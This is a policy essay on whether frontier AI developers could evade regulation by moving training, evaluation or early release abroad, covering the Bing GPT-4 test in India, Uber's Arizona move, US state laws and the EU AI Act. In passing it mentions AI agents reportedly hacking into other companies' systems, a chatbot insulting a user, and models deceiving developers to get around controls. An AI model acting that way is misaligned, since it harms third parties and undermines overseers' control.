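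Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things such as breaking into computer networks, are much easier to move. They need few chips, and testers can often use the model over a network while the weights stay where they are. Developers already give some of this work to other companies, and several incidents in 2026 arose in tests run by an outside contractor. A developer could hire a contractor in another country almost as easily. Castleman complained that chemical companies now avoid responsibility by working through suppliers and contractors, and the same complaint could then apply to AI developers. The main obstacle is the need for secrecy, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may produce instructions for making one.

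Early release is the easiest work to move, because the developer only has to choose which users get the new model. Computing costs seldom prevent a small trial. Gomes cites Stanford's estimate that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

### The early GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft writes that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4.

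In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. On 23 November, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what American journalists got from the new Bing the following February. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first reveal the Indian test.

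The New York Times made the dispute over the safety board public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some employees believed the Indian test used an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

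Microsoft later withdrew that denial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that after The New Yorker published an investigation in 2026, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about it. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that an independent director heard of it from an employee after a board meeting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended.

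Microsoft has reportedly confirmed which model it used. The claim that it bypassed the safety board still depends on accounts from people at OpenAI and from journalists' sources, though several of these agree. It is also unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model under the same name.

The case is weak evidence that AI companies go abroad to escape the law. The safety board was a private arrangement whose approval no American law required, so Microsoft could legally have skipped it for American users too. These accounts don't show that Microsoft chose India because of its laws. India has very many English speakers, which would make it an attractive test market whatever its laws were.

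The case is better evidence of how slowly warnings reach the people who could act on them. Gupta's complaint was on a public forum for more than two months before American journalists encountered the same behaviour and made it widely known. Union Carbide failed to send its warning about Institute to Bhopal in 1984, while in 2022 the warning came from India, and the safety board apparently learned of it too late or did not act on it.

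### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber is a clearer case of a technology company moving its tests to avoid a rule. In December 2016 it moved self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona after a dispute with California, which required a permit for such tests. Arizona did not require an application.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds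 before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed.

An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but she was looking at her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. Union Carbide India had similarly halved its MIC crew to save money. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, because it and Uber's self-driving system interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash.

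Most of these failings were Uber's, but the NTSB also named the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" as a contributing factor. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not having changed its requirements for other companies by the time the board finished its report. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also faults Uber's management and the limited public oversight.

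California's rules might not have prevented the death. The state's permit required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, but not a second person, and Uber's operator had completed a three-week course. The NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer. Still, a regulator who had to approve Uber's plan might have asked how the company would keep a lone operator attentive, and Arizona did not require anyone to ask.

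Uber left California over the state's testing permit, but other companies accepted it. By January 2019 California had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator in the car. Uber itself had returned by the time of the crash, when San Francisco was one of its five test locations. After the crash it restarted testing in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Pennsylvania had by then introduced a voluntary permit, and all six companies testing there applied for one. State officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval.

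Uber moved its cars because it was easy. It could put them on trucks, keep its engineers where they were and stay in the same national market. Evaluation and early release are the AI work most like this. A large training run would be harder to move, more like the MIC unit at Institute, which its owners kept running for decades as the rules tightened.

### What a developer would gain by leaving

Federal AI rules in the United States are largely voluntary, so a company has little reason to leave the country to escape them. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that voluntary measures by individual companies were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

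Federal policy has been mostly hands-off, but in June 2026 the White House pushed for limits on the latest models. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported mounting criticism of the change. According to Politico reporting cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), some AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

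Unpredictable restrictions like these could be a stronger reason to leave than a strict law, because a company can budget for a law. But a government that intervenes case by case can also punish a company for leaving, by refusing export licences for chips and cancelling its own contracts with the company. A developer that moved abroad would still depend on American chips and customers, so it would still be vulnerable to the government it had angered by leaving.

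Written rules differ more elsewhere. The European Union has a binding law for the most powerful models. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but most states have not. Moving from California to another state would cost much less than moving abroad, because the company would need no export licence and could keep using the same data centres. The Uber case makes this the most plausible kind of move. The company would escape the state's law only if that law applied to the place where it does the work, since a law covering every model on sale in the state would still apply after the company left.

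Companies can also try to get rid of a state's rules without moving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but never became law. If it had, a developer would have gained most of the benefit of leaving California at a small part of the cost.

Lower liability gives AI developers less reason to move work abroad than it gave Union Carbide. A developer that trains a model in a country with low damages might still have to pay higher damages elsewhere, for example if the model disrupts a hospital in Ohio. The saving would be more like Union Carbide's if the developer released a risky model early to users in that country, since they would be the first people harmed.

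A strict federal law could change these calculations. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A ban on release would probably be hard to escape by moving abroad, because the company would still want to sell in the United States. Rules for training and internal use would be easier to escape if they covered only work on American soil, and the independent experts would not see work done abroad if their access stopped at the border.

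### What AI companies have threatened, and what they did

The best-known threat to leave came from OpenAI. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI law, Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that the company might leave the EU if the regulations were too strict. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and OpenAI stayed.

That threat was different from the one residents of the Kanawha Valley feared. Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from a market, and OpenAI already did its main work in the United States, so Europeans would have lost ChatGPT but few jobs. OpenAI would also have lost millions of customers, which may be why it didn't carry out the threat.

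American developers more often warn their own government that China will overtake the United States than threaten to leave. Abiri quotes OpenAI on "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google on a "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle. This warning can have the same effect on legislators as a threat to leave, and it is harder to test because no company has to move. In Abiri's view, governments and companies use it to justify abandoning safety rules, even though any lead a country gains this way is likely to disappear within months.

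Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. American executives' complaints about ad hoc restrictions give this some support. But much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules for industry. These rules tend to have small effects on competitiveness on average, though the effect on the most mobile work can be large, as it was for the battery recyclers that moved work to Mexico.

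Gomes argues nearly the opposite, that restrictions push AI activity into places with less oversight. The evidence for this is mostly about users and buyers. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, for example, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. People who cannot get a model or a chip legally do look for another source, but that doesn't show that a company with thousands of staff and several data centres would move abroad.

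The pauses in training that American developers announced in 2026 might show whether work moves abroad when it stops at home. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research but moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security, with more than 100 others due to follow.

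No company is known to have moved work abroad since the pauses. This is only weak evidence that companies wouldn't do so, partly because little time has passed and a company could quietly run smaller experiments at a foreign site. More importantly, Anthropic imposed the delay on itself, and a company that can end its own pause at any time gains nothing by moving the work abroad. A pause ordered by a government over the company's objections would be a better test.

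### Building abroad without leaving

An American developer may have reasons other than escaping regulation to put a data centre in the Gulf or India. Electricity may be cheaper or available sooner, a foreign government may pay part of the cost, and local customers get faster answers from a nearby site. Some governments also want their citizens' data to stay in the country.

A developer's conduct at a foreign site is better evidence of its motive than its statements when the site opens. If it runs the same work in both countries, under the same security and safety procedures, it is probably expanding. It would be more suspicious if the developer stopped one kind of training or testing at home soon after a new rule and started it abroad. Exports of used batteries to Mexico similarly rose within months of the American lead limit. Outsiders could look for this pattern only if developers disclosed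 where they do each kind of work, because a data centre's location is hard to hide but outsiders can't see what its chips are running.

A company can build a foreign site for cheap power and later use it for work that it would not do at home. Union Carbide similarly went to Bhopal for the Indian market, and its subsidiary cut back on safety there later. A developer with a large foreign site would already have the chips, power and export licence it needed, so it could respond to a new rule at home by moving a training run there in months rather than years.

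## Which AI laws apply wherever the work is done

Moving work abroad frees a developer from a rule only if the rule depends on where the work happens. India's factory law covered the Bhopal plant because the plant was in India, and OSHA had no authority there for the same reason. A rule can also apply because of where a company sells its product, where it is based, or where its equipment came from. Most of the new AI laws apply on at least one of these other grounds.

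### What triggers each rule

| Rule | What triggers it | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Putting a model on the EU market | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Size of the model and the developer, with no place named | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
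| New York's RAISE Act | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Registration: work in Illinois. Other duties: no place named | January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US chip export controls | Origin of the chips, their destination and their user | In force | Refused licences, fines and prison |
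| White House accord | A company's signature | September 2026 | None |

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties wherever it is based. It must document how it trained and tested the model. If training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Act mostly does not cover the work that a developer would have most reason to move abroad.

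California's law has no such exemption. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a company can't get below that threshold by moving its training to a foreign subsidiary with no revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't require the training, the model or the customers to be in California.

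California's ability to enforce this elsewhere is less certain. Its courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside California unless the legislature clearly meant it to. That presumption would not help a company based in San Francisco much, because the company writes its safety rules and decides on releases there. A company that had moved its headquarters to Texas would have a better argument that the statute does not apply.

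The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with trade beyond their borders. The limit is still quite loose, because a model on servers in the Gulf is arguably operating partly in New York if an engineer in Manhattan uses it.

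The reach of the Illinois law is less clear. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), reads the whole law as covering only developers that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in the state. But in the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that first passed the state Senate, that limit appears only in the duty to register. Nearly every large developer has customers in Illinois, so the difference would matter mainly before a model's release.

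Export controls apply to chips wherever they go and whoever owns them, but they are mainly meant to keep computing power from China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An American developer with a licence for its own foreign site can comply with export controls without running any safety tests.

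The White House accord has the fewest geographic limits but the least legal force. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant to apply during both training and deployment, and nothing in the published wording confines them to the United States. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

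Congress could change much of this. As of 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues write. That would cover some of what developers do with models they never sell.

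### A model trained abroad and sold in Europe

Suppose an AI developer based in San Francisco has an office in New York and billions of dollars in revenue. In January 2027, it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations at its own data centre in a country without an AI law. It tests the model there, uses it only internally for six months, and then sells it in Europe.

The first official to look at the project would probably be in the Commerce Department, because the company needed a licence to export the chips. That official would ask who was going to use the chips and whether they might end up in China.

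Once training starts, the company is a frontier developer under California law. It must already have published a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. It does not have to tell California that training has begun or where it is taking place. If its engineers in New York work on the model, New York's law applies too, and the company must register. It must list its owners, its offices in the state and its contacts when it registers, but it does not have to disclose where its data centres are.

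The company could hire a local contractor to run dangerous-capability evaluations. Under both state laws, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so the company would not have to publish a report at this stage. Developers must notify the EU within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's computing threshold, but the company could reply that it had not yet decided to sell the model in Europe.

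Even a serious accident during testing might stay private. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* mentions Reuters' report that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of their AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. If this model did the same, California and New York would require a report only if someone died or was injured, if the harm was catastrophic (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of such a catastrophe. Many break-ins would meet none of these conditions, though a victim that found out could still call the police.

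During the six months of internal deployment, the company would send California a summary of any assessment it had made of the risks from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, so there would normally be two. New York would get the same summaries if staff there used the model. The summaries are confidential, and the laws largely let the company decide how thorough the underlying assessments are.

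Neither law gives officials the power to inspect the data centre. Both laws depend heavily on employees to report problems, and California protects employees who do so if their job is to manage these risks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. The foreign testers, who might know most about the model's dangerous abilities, would therefore have no protection under this law if they reported those abilities.

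The EU would probably have no role in these six months. But under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, a model used purely internally falls outside the rules only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others. If the unreleased model was writing much of the code for products the company already sold in Europe, the Commission, the EU's executive, could argue that the model was effectively on the market.

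Selling a model brings far more scrutiny. California requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, even if every customer is European, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to any third party. The report must include a summary of the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures, which go directly to regulators.

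The company must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its technical documentation for ten years. The Commission can demand further documents, test the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. By then the company has finished the riskiest period. The Commission can find out what the model can do now, but it would depend mostly on the company's records to learn what the model did during testing and internal use.

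Auditors could fill part of that gap from 2028, when Illinois will start requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not tie the payment to the result. In this example, the model would have been trained, used and sold before the first audit was due.

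### Safety frameworks as worldwide standards

After Bhopal, chemical companies announced that they would apply one standard everywhere. AI developers' safety frameworks could also set one standard everywhere, and they are better suited to it in one respect, because the state laws require a framework to cover the developer's frontier models rather than particular sites. A framework therefore applies to a model in the Persian Gulf as much as to one in Texas.

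These laws cover partners less well. A company that only runs another developer's model is not a frontier developer under them and needs no framework of its own. The early test of GPT-4 in India shows why this matters, because Microsoft ran it, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord.

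Contractors get somewhat more attention. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out. A developer's framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. But if the developer sends the weights to a foreign contractor, the transfer is authorised.

The larger problem is that the developer writes the standard and can lower it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's law does not prevent this, but it requires a developer that makes an important change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

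California's law makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its own safety standard. Union Carbide's manual required cold storage for MIC, but its subsidiary turned off the refrigeration without telling anyone outside. A large AI developer that broke its own framework in that way could face a suit from California's attorney general. It could legally drop the precaution by rewriting the framework first, but then customers, journalists and its own staff would see the change. California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

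### Ways to reach work done abroad

Cloud companies could do some of the checking. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these companies keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. Providers could probably tell from their existing billing records and hardware-use data whether a customer was training a frontier model, and how much computing it had used. The proposal applies to the company that runs the data centre rather than to the building, so an American provider's foreign sites could fall under American rules.

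Such a provider could report an undeclared training run but not an unsafe one, because, as Heim and colleagues accept, providers can't currently check whether a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data. Some developers also own their data centres or have exclusive deals with a provider, and would in effect be reporting on themselves. The proposal covers such companies, but a regulator would have to audit them. If only one country adopted the scheme, developers could turn to a foreign provider, so Heim and colleagues say its success depends on many countries joining.

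*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes putting pressure on governments. An international body would certify whether a country's oversight of AI meets a minimum standard. Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting chips to those countries. In the example, the host country would have to pass and enforce an AI law before the company could sell its model in Europe or equip the site.

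This is the only one of these remedies that would give the host country's government a strong reason to regulate. It would also be the hardest for everyone else to carry out. The United States and China would have to accept outside judgment of their own rules, and customs officers can't easily tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a product. Certification might also reward laws that are poorly enforced, like India's factory law at Bhopal. The certifying body would need to look at actual inspections, which governments may resist.

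The United States could act sooner by attaching safety conditions to chip exports. A similar Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, would have required American companies with a general export licence to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The rule was meant to protect national security, but it would also have made it hard to move large training runs abroad. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A safety version could require licence holders to run the same tests abroad as at home and to admit inspectors.

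An export licence gives the government strong control over chips before they leave the country but weaker control afterwards, when officials have to find out how the chips are being used. The Commerce Department already struggles to find out where they are. Lau and colleagues report that its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of smuggling, and that the department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Licensing is also open to lobbying. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, after the administration agreed to such sales under pressure from Nvidia. Officials who set aside security concerns for a large exporter might do the same with safety conditions. Buyers who disliked the conditions could also buy Chinese chips instead, though these would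 be a poor substitute for a company trying to stay at the frontier.

Legislators could also make a parent company pay for harm from its models, even when a subsidiary, partner or contractor was running them. Union Carbide was partly protected because a subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, and this rule would remove that protection. To work well, it would have to apply even if the parent didn't know of the danger, since otherwise companies would benefit from not asking about risks. Present laws do little of this. New York's law doesn't let victims sue for violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

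Developers would fairly object to liability for a model they have sold, since they can't control what every customer does with it. That objection is much weaker for a model that only they and their contractors have used. A more serious problem is that liability applies only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Victims would also have to trace the damage to a particular model, and a developer that used the model secretly would hold most of the evidence.

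Smaller changes to existing laws would help with the example, be less burdensome, and not need another country's consent. California could require developers to say where they train and test their models and which contractors take part. It could also require a risk assessment before internal deployment begins, and a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computers, even if it does no damage.

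### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Opponents say these proposals would push AI work, and eventually the companies, to places with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues, who are outside industry, also warn of this. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. He was thinking mainly of smaller businesses, which state frontier laws largely exempt.

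There is some evidence for withdrawal. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. Europeans went without the models while Meta kept developing them elsewhere.

The usual reply to the concern that developers will move abroad is that few can afford to give up a large market. If a law applies to every model sold in Europe, a developer that moves its laboratory must still comply or lose its European customers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that the United Kingdom lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", so a strict British law would give a developer more reason to stay away. American states are in a stronger position than their size suggests, because a developer that wants to sell across the United States can hardly leave out California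 and New York.

The reply is mostly right for models on sale. Meta's refusal applied to only some products and was temporary, and OpenAI threatened to leave the EU but did not. But access to a market gives a developer a reason to comply only for the products it wants to sell there. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own research, it loses no customers by ignoring European rules on that model, and it can still sell a weaker one that complies.

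Strict rules on sale could make this problem slightly worse by giving developers a reason to delay release and use the model internally for longer. Rules on training and internal use therefore have to bind the company itself. For now, the United States is best placed to impose such rules, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters and staff there, and these are harder to move than a training run.
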